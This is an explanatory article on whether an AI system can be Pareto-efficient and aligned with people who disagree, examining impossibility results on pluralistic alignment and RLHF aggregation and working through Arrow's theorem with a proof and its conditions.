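# Can an AI system be Pareto-efficient and aligned with people who disagree? The impossibility proofs and what they assume

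## What does it mean to align an AI system with people who disagree?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human intentions, preferences or values. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that this usual description leaves open what or whose values count. The omission matters little when a system has one user and one narrow task. But when a chatbot has millions of users, they disagree about politics, religion, how blunt an answer should be and which requests a machine should refuse, and whoever trains the chatbot has to turn all those wishes into one pattern of behaviour.

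Social choice theory, a field between economics and philosophy, studies how groups can combine conflicting wishes into one decision. Its most famous results are impossibility theorems, which show that no procedure can have all of certain properties that seem desirable. Some writers on AI have concluded from these theorems that no system can serve everyone. Whether that follows depends on what "serving everyone" means and on what each proof assumes.

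### Preferences, profiles and rules

The theory starts from a fixed set of options and a fixed group of people. In an election the options are the candidates, but for a language model they are less obvious. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists several possibilities: a few sampled answers to one prompt, every possible answer to it, or probability distributions over answers, since language models already answer partly at random. One could even treat each possible setting of the network's weights as an option, though nobody could sensibly rank those.

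Here, a person's preferences are a ranking of the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties. The ranking must cover every pair of options and be transitive, so that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. A preference profile lists everyone's preferences over the same set of options. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns each preference profile into one collective ranking, choice or policy. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, a rule amounts to a table that gives an output for every admissible profile, including disagreements that never come up. Three people ranking three options can produce 2,197 profiles, because each person has 13 possible rankings when ties are allowed.

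*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) disputes that alignment should be based on people's preferences. It argues that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, and that adding up stated preferences may miss what is good for people. It proposes that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social role and negotiated by the stakeholders. If this view is right, the theorems are less relevant to AI. They still have some relevance because the people negotiating will rank the candidate standards differently, and those rankings form a preference profile to which the theorems can apply.

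### Ann and Bob

Take two people and three possible answers to the same question. Ann ranks them X, Y, Z. Bob ranks them Y, X, Z.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient (after the economist Vilfredo Pareto) when no available alternative is better for someone and worse for no one. X and Y are both efficient, although neither is best for both people. Ann's favourite is X and Bob's is Y, so a move from X to Y would be worse for Ann, a move from Y to X would be worse for Bob, and a move from either to Z would be worse for both. Z is not efficient, because both people would gain from a move to X or Y.

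Efficiency on its own is always attainable when the number of options is finite. From any inefficient option, we can move to one that is better for someone and worse for no one. These moves can never return to an earlier option, because whoever gained would have to lose that gain. They must therefore end, and they can only end at an efficient option. A quicker method is to let Ann decide, with Bob choosing among her favourites if she has several. The result is efficient because no option is better for Ann, and any option better for Bob would be worse for her. This method treats Bob badly, but efficiency does not rule it out.

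An AI system can't be best for everyone if two people's first choices conflict, and no theorem is needed to show this. Randomising doesn't help. If one person prefers answer X and the other prefers Y, a model that gives each answer half the time gives each person their second choice half the time.

In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three respectable voting methods pick three different winners from the same 23 voters' rankings of options A, B and C. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, and C wins with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the method discards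 the narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins. Every option is some voter's first choice and no voter ranks two options equally, so all three are efficient, and efficiency gives no reason to choose among them.

Pareto efficiency alone is easy to achieve, so an impossibility theorem that includes a Pareto requirement must combine it with another requirement, such as respect for individual rights.

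### Efficient outcomes and the Pareto principle

Pareto efficiency is a property of an outcome, whereas the Pareto principle requires a rule's collective ranking to put A above B whenever everyone prefers A to B. The literature often uses one name for both. For instance, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives "Pareto efficiency" as another name for unanimity, its term for the Pareto principle.

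A rule can choose efficient winners and still produce a full ranking that violates the Pareto principle. Plurality rule, which ranks options by how many people put them first, is an example. Its winners are efficient as long as nobody's ranking has ties, because each winner is someone's favourite. But suppose there is a fourth answer, W, which both Ann and Bob place below Z. X and Y have one first place each, while Z and W have none, so plurality rule ties Z with W even though both people prefer Z. This hardly matters for an election, but it matters more for a language model if the training process uses a score for every answer, including the bad ones.

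When some people are indifferent, a ranking can obey the Pareto principle and still put an inefficient option first. If Ann prefers A to B and Bob is indifferent between them, B is not efficient, but the principle does not require ranking A above B, because not *everyone* prefers A. If no one is indifferent between any two options, the top option in a ranking that obeys the principle is always efficient.

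### How strongly people care

Rankings are ordinal, meaning they show which option a person prefers but not by how much. Cardinal preferences also include the size of the difference. Suppose Ann scores X, Y and Z at 10, 9 and 0, while Bob scores them at 1, 10 and 0. Their rankings are the same as before, but it looks as if Ann would barely mind getting Y and Bob would hate getting X. The totals are 19 for Y and 11 for X.

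Nothing so far fixes the size of Ann's unit compared with Bob's. Multiplying all her scores by 100 leaves her preferences and the relative gaps between her scores unchanged, but X now wins by 1,001 to 910. Adding the scores therefore requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that a gain to one person is larger or smaller than a gain to another. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded the modern theory, thought such comparisons had no meaning. Amartya Sen later extended Arrow's framework so that a theorist can state exactly which comparisons count as meaningful and work out what follows.

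### Training on human comparisons

The standard way to bring people's preferences into a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators, the people who judge the model's output, see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons and fit a reward model to them, that is, a function that gives each answer one number. They usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that A is preferred to B depends on the difference in their rewards:

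$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, penalizing it for differing too much from the model they started with.

Fitting a reward to annotators' judgments makes sense if there is one right ranking and annotators sometimes make mistakes. Halpern and colleagues explain that this procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. When annotators want different things, it becomes a rule for aggregating their preferences, even if nobody thought of it that way.

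Suppose Ann and Bob both compare every pair of answers, and the reward model can assign each answer any number. They disagree about whether X is better than Y, but both prefer either one to Z. The fitted rewards for X and Y are equal, and the reward for Z is lower. Two people who were indifferent between X and Y and chose between them at random could easily have produced the same data. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward. Training therefore makes Z much less likely but leaves the ratio between X and Y unchanged. If the original model gave Ann's favourite twice as often as Bob's, the trained model does too.

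Some developers have the model learn from a written list of principles, a "constitution", in place of some of the human comparisons. Halpern and colleagues note that this shifts the problem to the principles, because someone still has to combine people's preferences over them.

### Four meanings of "aligned with everyone"

The most demanding meaning is *best for each*: the system does what every person ranks first. Ann and Bob already rule it out.

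A system might instead be *acceptable to each* group. *Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has each group sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and defines universal alignment as the requirement that every action a policy may take is acceptable to every group. Whether this is possible depends on where people draw the line, not only on how they rank the actions. If Ann and Bob each accept their top two answers, X and Y both pass. If each accepts only a favourite, nothing passes, although X and Y are still efficient. Universal alignment can therefore be impossible, whereas efficiency can always be achieved.

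Alignment can also mean *obedience to unanimous preferences*, which is the Pareto principle. For Ann and Bob, it ranks X and Y above Z and leaves the other comparisons open. Even agreement only about what to avoid can be valuable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) suggests that "misalignment" may be an easier concept to agree on than "alignment" when stakeholders have diverse values, because people who share few goals still agree that a world in which humanity cannot survive would be bad. Halpern and colleagues regard unanimity as a minimum requirement because a reward model that violates it ignores the strongest possible signal of consensus.

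Finally, "aligned with everyone" can mean *fair by stated axioms*, where an axiom is a requirement that someone places on a rule. Anonymity requires that the result not depend on who holds which preferences. Neutrality requires equal treatment of the options, so that if two options trade places in everyone's ranking, they trade places in the result. Letting Ann decide everything produces efficient outcomes and respects every unanimous preference, but it fails anonymity.

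It is easy to confuse one meaning of "aligned" with another. Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) uses Sen's theorem about individual rights to conclude that "we cannot build artificial general intelligence aligned with all users' intentions." "Aligned" here means that each user's preferences prevail on matters private to that user. This is a reasonable goal, but a system could fall short of it and still never go against a preference that all its users share.

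### How to read an impossibility theorem

Even with only two people, no rule can always pick exactly one option, pick an efficient one, and satisfy both anonymity and neutrality. Suppose Ann ranks the options X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, X, Z, and the rule picks X. If X and Y trade places in both rankings, Ann has Y, X, Z and Bob has X, Y, Z, so by neutrality the rule must now pick Y. But these are the original two rankings with their owners exchanged, so by anonymity the rule must still pick X, which is a contradiction. The same argument excludes Y, and efficiency excludes Z because both people prefer X and Y to it.

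The proof shows that no rule can satisfy every condition on the list, but it doesn't show which condition is at fault. If any one of them is dropped, a rule can satisfy the rest. Without anonymity, the rule can let Ann decide. Without neutrality, it can break ties in alphabetical order. If it doesn't have to pick a single option, it can declare a tie between X and Y or toss a coin. Without efficiency, it can pick Z, which is even-handed but is the answer both people like least.

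Arrow called the conditions of his theorem, the best known impossibility theorem, "value judgments", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), and he recognised that a good rule need not always satisfy all of them. People who accept the mathematics can therefore draw very different lessons from it. The political scientist William Riker took the theorem as a proof that populist democracy is impossible. Sen took it to show that rankings contain too little information for good social decisions.

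One demand that is easy to overlook is the range of profiles a rule must handle. "No rule exists" usually means that no rule works for every possible profile, but the profiles that actually occur may involve no conflict. If Bob had ranked X first, for example, there would have been no conflict. The encyclopedia gives the example of a group dividing a pie, where each member cares only about the size of their own slice. A rule for that group doesn't need to handle people who want less pie.

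The other is the information that the rule may use. In the small theorem above, the rule uses only rankings. If it instead uses Ann's and Bob's original scores, on a common scale, it can pick Y by 19 to 11 while still treating both people and all three answers alike.

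## Can one policy be acceptable to every group?

Habib and colleagues argue that universal alignment is impossible. Universal alignment requires every action a policy may take to be acceptable to every group, so even a one-in-a-million chance of an action that one group rejects violates it. Each group only accepts or rejects an action, which provides less information than a ranking or score. A group's verdict can depend on the context, such as a user's question.

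### Disagreement about one action

The impossibility proof has three assumptions. Every group either accepts or rejects each action. In at least one context, one group accepts an action that another rejects. And every action the policy may take is acceptable to at least one group. Habib and colleagues add this last condition so that the policy can't pass by refusing to answer. They conclude that no single policy can be aligned with all groups.

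The three assumptions don't rule out a policy that every group accepts. Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, and a chatbot can answer "yes", answer "no" or lay out the arguments on both sides. One group accepts "yes" and the balanced answer, while the other accepts "no" and the balanced answer. All three assumptions hold, but a chatbot that always gives the balanced answer is acceptable to both groups because it avoids the answers they disagree about.

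The proof requires a context in which the groups' acceptable sets have no common member, so that some group will object to whatever the policy does. Habib and colleagues describe the groups' moral frameworks as "irreconcilably disjoint" when they state the result, but they formally assume only that two groups differ over one action. It is easy to find an action that two cultures judge differently. It is much harder to show that no action would satisfy both, because one has to rule out every alternative, and a language model can give an enormous number of answers.

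Checking the groups two at a time isn't enough either. If one group accepts only X and Y, another only Y and Z, and a third only X and Z, every pair of groups has an acceptable action in common, but no action is acceptable to all three.

If refusing counts as an action and at least one group accepts it, the assumption meant to exclude refusals fails to do so. If every group accepts refusing, universal alignment is easy. Removing refusals from the list of actions would rule them out even when nearly everyone wants one, for example when someone asks how to make a nerve agent.

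Still, the stronger premise is probably true in some contexts. Suppose a teenager asks how to get an abortion. One group may find it unacceptable to help and another may find it unacceptable not to, which leaves little room for a response that both would accept. One such context is enough to make universal alignment impossible across all contexts, but a policy that fails there can still be acceptable to every group in other contexts.

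Efficient actions exist even when no action is acceptable to every group. Following Habib and colleagues, we can say that a group prefers actions it accepts to actions it rejects and is otherwise indifferent. If some actions are acceptable to every group, those are the only efficient ones, since any other action is worse for at least one group and better for none. In the example with three groups, no action is acceptable to all three, but X, Y and Z are all efficient, and each is acceptable to two groups. Efficiency can therefore be a minimum requirement for any system, however much its users disagree. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes a similar requirement, "Pareto viability", as one of four conditions that any coherent policy must satisfy regardless of the values it serves.

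### A lottery that satisfies no one

Habib and colleagues also argue that aggregation can produce a policy misaligned with every group. Suppose there are N groups and N actions, and each group accepts only its own action. They say an algorithm maximising fairness or social welfare will choose each action with probability 1/N. This policy is aligned with no group. With three groups, for example, each gets an action it finds unacceptable two-thirds of the time.

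The policy is still Pareto-efficient. A group's expected score is the probability of its own action, and the probabilities add up to 1, so one group can gain only if another loses. Every other lottery over these actions is Pareto-efficient for the same reason, and all of them have a total welfare of 1, including the policy that always takes the first group's action. Maximising welfare therefore gives no reason to choose the uniform lottery over a policy that is fully aligned with one group. Habib and colleagues cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem at this step, but that theorem is about whether people can gain by misreporting their preferences, and it doesn't single out the uniform lottery.

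Fairness does single out the equal lottery, since no other lottery gives every group the same chance. The result then shows only that when groups have nothing in common, a policy that treats them equally won't fully satisfy any of them. The same is true of two friends who toss a coin to decide which film to watch, and most people think that is a reasonable way to decide.

Ordinary RLHF might not produce the uniform lottery. If the groups are equally large and annotators choose at random when they reject both answers, each group's favourite answer gets the same reward, as X and Y did with Ann and Bob. The favourites' relative probabilities then stay the same as in the original model, where they could be far from equal.

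The definition of misalignment is also very broad. A policy counts as universally misaligned if, for every group, there is *some* context in which it might do something that group rejects. A chatbot that sides with one group on one question and the other group on the next meets this definition, as does almost any settlement in which each side gives something up.

### How many groups can a lottery satisfy?

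Habib and colleagues then relax the yes-or-no verdicts. Each group now scores actions from 0 to 1, and a policy is aligned with a group if the group's expected score is at least some threshold τ. Each group gives its favourite action a 1 and every other action a low score ε, which is below τ. The uniform lottery gives each group

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N},$$

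and this is less than τ when

$$N > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\tau-\varepsilon}.$$

With ε = 0.2 and τ = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 2.67. Two groups would each score 0.6 and be satisfied. With three groups, each scores about 0.47, which is below τ, and with ten, each scores 0.28.

The algebra is correct, and with a common threshold it also shows that no other lottery over the favourites could satisfy all three groups. A group needs its favourite at least 37.5% of the time to reach an expected score of 0.5, so three groups would need 112.5% between them. But a policy can avoid failing every group by tossing a coin between two groups' favourites, which gives those groups an expected score of 0.6 each and the third group 0.2. A developer has to choose between satisfying two groups and treating all three alike, and both policies are efficient.

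All of this assumes that there is no compromise action. Suppose we add an answer that every group scores at 0.6. A policy that always gives this answer satisfies everyone, no matter how many groups there are. With three groups, the uniform lottery over favourites is then no longer efficient, because every group would prefer the compromise. A single group with such sharp preferences does not make universal alignment impossible, contrary to what Habib and colleagues suggest, because the other groups may be happy with that group's favourite.

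The answer depends on how often people who disagree could still accept the same option. The pairwise comparisons that developers collect for RLHF can't settle this, because an annotator who picks A over B may find both acceptable or neither. Habib and colleagues recommend asking people which options they approve of and which they would veto. Such data would directly test the premise missing from their proof.

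### One reward for several groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier impossibility result about how well a policy trained on a single reward model can serve groups with different preferences. When developers pool everyone's comparisons, the reward model fits an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplies.

Suppose 80% of the comparisons between X and Y come from a group that picks X nine times out of ten, and 20% come from a group that picks Y nine times out of ten. X wins 74% of the pooled comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward about 1.05 higher than Y's. Fitted to either group alone, the model would put that group's preferred option ahead by 2.2, so the pooled reward understates the majority's preference and has the wrong sign for the minority.

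Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the distance between the parameters of the pooled reward and those of a group's own reward is at least

$$\frac{d\,(1-\eta)}{4D}.$$

Here η is the group's share of the data, D is an upper limit on the size of the features the reward model uses, and d measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, d is the difference between their probabilities of picking X, which is 0.8 in the example. The bound is four times as large for the group with 20% of the data as for the group with 80%.

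They then derive a lower bound on the "alignment gap", which is how much a group loses when developers optimise for the pooled reward instead of for that group alone. Each policy is scored by the group's own reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The derivation assumes unlimited data, rewards that are linear in fixed features, and a policy that gives every answer at least some minimum probability. It also assumes that the reward model can exactly fit both each group's preferences and the pooled ones. This is a strong assumption, because pooled preferences usually don't follow the Bradley–Terry model even when each group's preferences do.

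The formula for the gap also needs correcting, because the printed proof leaves out the constants that make the policies' probabilities add up to 1 and drops a square in the final step. The basic claim holds without the formula. Each reward has a unique best policy, so a group loses something whenever the pooled reward produces a different policy from the one its own reward would have produced.

However, this gap measures the distance from a group's *best* policy. If two groups have different best policies, any single policy leaves a gap for at least one of them, however many reward models the developers used. The theorem quantifies the conflict between Ann's and Bob's first choices, and a positive gap doesn't show that a policy is inefficient.

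Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. When they pooled everyone's preferences into a single reward model, the reviews came out positive and long. But a review can be both positive and short, so one policy could have suited both groups. They obtained such a policy with a different method, which sorts annotators into groups, fits a reward model to each, and keeps training on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

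A larger experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2 and groups whose preferences conflicted more sharply. GPT-4 simulated users who wanted answers an elementary school student could understand and users who wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. With equal numbers of each, a single reward model predicted the two groups' choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The policy trained on that reward model beat the original model 55% of the time by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. With the alternative method, those rates were 57.5% and 60%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons on only 50 prompts, so the majority's small gain means little, but minorities also gained about 10 points in each of two similar experiments.

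*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) later suggested a shortcut of identifying the least favourable reward model and training only on that. This doesn't work in general. If Ann and Bob want opposite answers equally strongly, and the original model gives both answers equally often, the best policy for whoever is worse off is to give each answer half the time. Training on either person's reward alone doesn't produce that policy.

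### Communication costs and undecidability

Two results from 2026 sound like further proofs that alignment is impossible, but neither is about conflicting preferences.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some human and some artificial, who exchange messages about M objectives. Each objective assigns a number to every possible state of the world, and all the agents use the same objectives. They differ only in their prior beliefs and in their information about which state is the real one. They count as agreeing when, with high probability, their expected values for each objective differ by no more than a tolerance ε. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange on the order of

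$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of agents quadruples this bound.

This makes agreement harder to reach, but not impossible. Nayebi also gives an algorithm that brings the agents to agreement with any desired probability short of certainty, and recommends settling on a small set of objectives to make agreement easier. But agreement of this kind would not resolve a conflict of preferences. Suppose four objectives measure how much Ann and Bob would each enjoy answers X and Y. Even if Ann and Bob exchanged messages until they agreed exactly on all four numbers, Ann would still want X and Bob would still want Y.

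King's College London publicised the other result in *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), which announced that perfect alignment is "mathematically impossible". The study behind it, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), relies on Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In the study's *Supplementary Information*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues imagine an AI agent that simulates a program. The agent's outputs settle down if the program stops and keep fluctuating if it doesn't. A general method for telling whether an agent's outputs will settle down would solve the halting problem, so no such method can exist.

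The proof rules out a test that works for every conceivable agent, but particular agents can still be predictable, such as a program that always answers "no". It also doesn't show that any given agent is misaligned, since an agent's behaviour could settle on something terrible or keep varying among answers that everyone likes. A developer needs only one good system that they can check, not a method for checking all possible systems. The proof therefore doesn't support the conclusion Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues draw from it, that steering an AI system is impossible.

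Their argument would be unchanged if there were only one person in the world. But Ann and Bob's conflict arises even with a completely predictable system, such as a fixed table of questions and answers, because the table can have only one answer to their question and they want different ones.

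## What does Arrow's theorem prove?

Suppose 30% of a chatbot's users rank three possible answers in the order 1, 2, 3. Another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. In this example from *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, 55% of users prefer answer 1 to answer 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1. Each user's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785.

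Whichever answer the developer picks, a majority would prefer a different one. Holding two votes in a row doesn't help, because the order of the votes decides the result. If 1 faces 2 first, 1 wins and then loses to 3. If 2 faces 3 first, 2 wins and then loses to 1. If 3 faces 1 first, 3 wins and then loses to 2. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 paper that introduced his theorem, Arrow saw this problem in how Congress had handled federal aid to schools. The options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

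Arrow listed properties that a good voting rule might have and asked which rules have all of them, whereas Condorcet and his successors had mostly studied one rule at a time.

### The conditions and Arrow's reasons for them

Take at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two. Arrow's theorem is that no rule for turning people's rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

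- The rule works for every preference profile (the full domain).
- The collective ranking is complete and transitive, as each person's ranking is, so it never contains a cycle.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B (the Pareto principle).
- The collective ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B (independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA).
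- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the collective preferences.

Arrow wanted the full domain because someone who designs a rule before knowing what people want has to allow for every possible combination of rankings. The theorem holds under a weaker assumption, which in the 1950 version is that people might rank some three of the options in any way.

Arrow wanted a complete and transitive ranking because communities choose again and again, and some options may be unavailable each time. A community with a ranking can simply take the highest option still available. The economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow was expecting a group to have the properties of an individual. Arrow then gave a different reason, that transitivity stops the result from depending on the order of the votes.

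Arrow originally derived the Pareto principle from three other conditions instead of assuming it. The first was that an option never falls in the collective ranking because people come to like it more. The second was that no collective preference is fixed regardless of what people want, and the third was IIA. He later wrote that nobody could dispute the Pareto principle except on a philosophy of "systematically denying people whatever they want".

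IIA is the most controversial condition. Arrow thought that if a candidate dies after people have voted, officials should cross out that candidate's name on every ballot and count again, and that the survivors' results shouldn't depend on the dead candidate. The points systems clubs often use can fail this test. Suppose two voters rank four candidates X, Y, Z, W, a third ranks them Z, W, X, Y, and places are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. X wins with 10 points to Z's 8. If Y dies and places are now worth 3, 2 and 1, X and Z tie at 7, even though every voter ranked Y below X.

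The example doesn't quite fit the condition because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody's preferences change when a candidate dies, whereas IIA compares profiles in which people have different preferences. Arrow's second argument was that nobody can observe preferences about options that aren't available. But IIA also excludes preferences about available options. The political scientist Gerry Mackie gave the example of the 2000 US presidential election, where a rule that satisfies IIA must compare George W. Bush with Al Gore without considering how voters ranked Ralph Nader, who was on the same ballot.

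IIA also excludes indirect evidence of how strongly people feel. If someone ranks ten options between A and B, we might guess that the choice between A and B matters a lot to them, but the rule can't use this. Arrow accepted this restriction because he already rejected interpersonal comparisons of utility.

The last condition is mostly uncontroversial, but a "dictator" in this sense need not have any power. The encyclopedia's example is Zelig, who always adopts the preferences of whoever is sitting closest. On a committee of three that votes by majority, Zelig is always on the winning side and therefore counts as a dictator. The full domain excludes such cases because it includes profiles in which Zelig disagrees with everyone else, and a dictator has to win in those too.

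### A proof

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a proof in four steps. The proof assumes that a rule meets all the conditions except perhaps the last, and shows that the rule must have a dictator.

*Step 1.* Pick any option B. If each person ranks B either first or last, the collective ranking must also put B first or last, even if people are evenly split. Suppose it didn't. Since the ranking is complete, there would be two other options, A and C, with A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C. Now let everyone move C above A while leaving B where it is. The full domain assumption requires the rule to rank the options for this new profile too. B is at one end of every person's ranking, so nobody's comparison of B with A or C has changed. By IIA, A is still at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. By transitivity, A is at least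 as high as C. But everyone now prefers C to A, so the Pareto principle puts C above A, which is a contradiction.

*Step 2.* If everyone ranks B last, the Pareto principle puts B last in the collective ranking too. Suppose people then move B from last place to first, one person at a time. Once everyone has moved it, the Pareto principle puts B first. Step 1 rules out any position in between, so B must jump from last to first when one particular person, Petra, moves it. This step requires a finite number of people. With infinitely many, there might be no single person whose move causes the jump, and the theorem no longer holds.

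*Step 3.* Petra decides between any two options A and C other than B. In any profile where she prefers A to C, IIA lets us move B anywhere in the voters' rankings without affecting the collective ranking of A and C. The last row of the table shows where to put it.

| Profile | People who moved before Petra | Petra | People who moved after Petra | Collective ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before Petra's move | B first | B last | B last | B last |
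| Just after Petra's move | B first | B first | B last | B first |
| Test profile | B first | A above B above C | B last | A above B above C |

In the test profile, everyone compares A with B as they did just before Petra's move, when the collective ranking put B last. By IIA, the collective ranking still puts A above B. Everyone compares B with C as they did just after her move, when the collective ranking put B first, so it likewise puts B above C. By transitivity, it puts A above C. We assumed nothing about how the other people rank A and C, so the collective ranking of A and C matches Petra's even if everyone else disagrees with her.

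*Step 4.* Petra also decides between B and any other option A. Repeating the first three steps with a third option C in the role of B produces someone who decides every pair without C, including A and B. That person must be Petra, because in step 2 the collective ranking of A and B changed when only Petra changed her ranking, and so she is a dictator.

With three people, three options and no ties, there are 216 profiles and more than 10<sup>168</sup> ways of assigning a collective ranking to each of them. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) shows that the conditions reduce these to eight rules. Three are dictatorships, one is majority rule, one follows the minority unless everyone agrees, and three do the opposite of what one particular person wants unless everyone agrees.

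Majority rule and minority rule both fail on a Condorcet cycle. A rule that contradicts the first person fails when the three people rank the options ZYX, YZX and ZXY. The first person prefers Y to X and Z to Y, so the rule puts X above Y and Y above Z. But everyone prefers Z to X, so the rule also has to put Z above X, which completes a cycle. The only rules left are the three dictatorships.

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) extends D'Antoni's approach to rankings with ties and strengthens the result. If a rule meets every condition except transitivity, some profile makes it produce a cycle that runs through *all* the options. This is worse than a cycle among three of ten options, which might still leave a fourth that beats all the others.

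### What each condition rules out

If we drop any one of the conditions, some rule meets the rest.

| Condition dropped | A rule that meets the others |
|---|---|
| At least three options | Majority rule between two options |
| Full domain | Majority rule on single-peaked preferences, with an odd number of people |
| Completeness | The unanimity ranking |
| Transitivity | Majority rule |
| Pareto principle | One fixed ranking, whatever people want |
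| IIA | The Borda count |
| No dictator | A copy of one person's ranking |

For every 100 users in the 30/45/25 profile, the Borda count gives 120 points to answer 2, 95 to answer 3 and 85 to answer 1, so there is no longer a cycle. The rule also always satisfies the Pareto principle, because an option that everyone prefers to another gets more points from every person. But if the 45% who rank the answers 2, 3, 1 change their ranking to 2, 1, 3, answer 1 gets 130 points and overtakes answer 2, which still has 120. This happens even though nobody has changed how they rank answer 1 relative to answer 2.

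It is debatable whether that is a defect. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, describes a weaker version of IIA that the Borda count satisfies. This version lets the comparison of two options also depend on how many other options each person ranks between them. The 45% used to rank answer 3 between 2 and 1 and now rank nothing there, which might mean they care less about the difference. But it might not, because the number of options in between depends on what happens to be on the list, and anyone can increase it by adding near-copies of an option.

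Restricting the domain works if people's preferences have the right structure. Suppose the options are short, medium and long answers. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite length and likes answers less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority rule then always gives a transitive ranking, provided the number of voters is odd. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ordered from the shortest favourite to the longest. It beats any shorter answer because the median voter and everyone after them in the order prefer it, and they make up more than half of the group. The same reasoning works against any longer answer.

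Morreau (2025) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that Condorcet's cycle can't arise from single-peaked preferences, however we order the options. With three options, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. In the 30/45/25 profile, every answer is somebody's last choice, so none can be the middle one.

With an even number of voters, majority rule can give inconsistent results even when preferences are single-peaked. If one person ranks three options CAB and another ranks them BCA, their preferences are single-peaked along the order B, C, A. Majority rule ties A with B and B with C, but puts C above A because both people prefer it. Adding an imaginary voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking along the same order solves this problem, and if all the real voters prefer one option to another, majority rule still ranks it higher.

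Arrow favored restricting the domain. He concluded that people's values must already be similar enough, and he showed that assuming everyone is selfish doesn't avoid the theorem's result. Suppose two people share ten loaves of bread and ten bottles of wine. The first could get five loaves and one bottle, four loaves and two bottles, or three of each, with the rest going to the second. Even if both people care only about their own share and always want more, they could rank these three divisions in any order, so the theorem still applies. There is some evidence that discussion can bring people's preferences closer to single-peaked. But answers differ in tone and content as well as length, and people who agree on what "longer" means may still disagree about which of these matters most.

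The unanimity ranking puts A above B when everyone prefers A to B, and otherwise leaves them unranked. It is transitive, satisfies IIA and the Pareto principle, and has no dictator. But in the 30/45/25 profile, no two answers are ranked the same way by everyone, so it leaves them all unranked. It also gives every person a veto, since one objection prevents a ranking. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) proves that, with at least four options, any rule that gives transitive but possibly incomplete rankings and obeys the Pareto principle gives at least one person a veto, even under a weakened IIA.

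Weakening transitivity leads to similar trouble. One proposal requires it only for strict preferences, not for ties. This would allow the collective ranking in the CAB and BCA example, where only the ties violate transitivity. The economist Charles Plott showed that this weaker requirement is enough to stop the final choice from depending on how the options are divided up along the way. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that every such rule that meets Arrow's other requirements, leaving aside the ban on dictators, creates an oligarchy. This is a group whose members get their way whenever they all agree, and each of whom can block any collective preference that goes against their own. An oligarchy with only one member is a dictatorship. If the rule treats everyone alike, the oligarchy has to include everyone, so one person can block a preference shared by 999 others.

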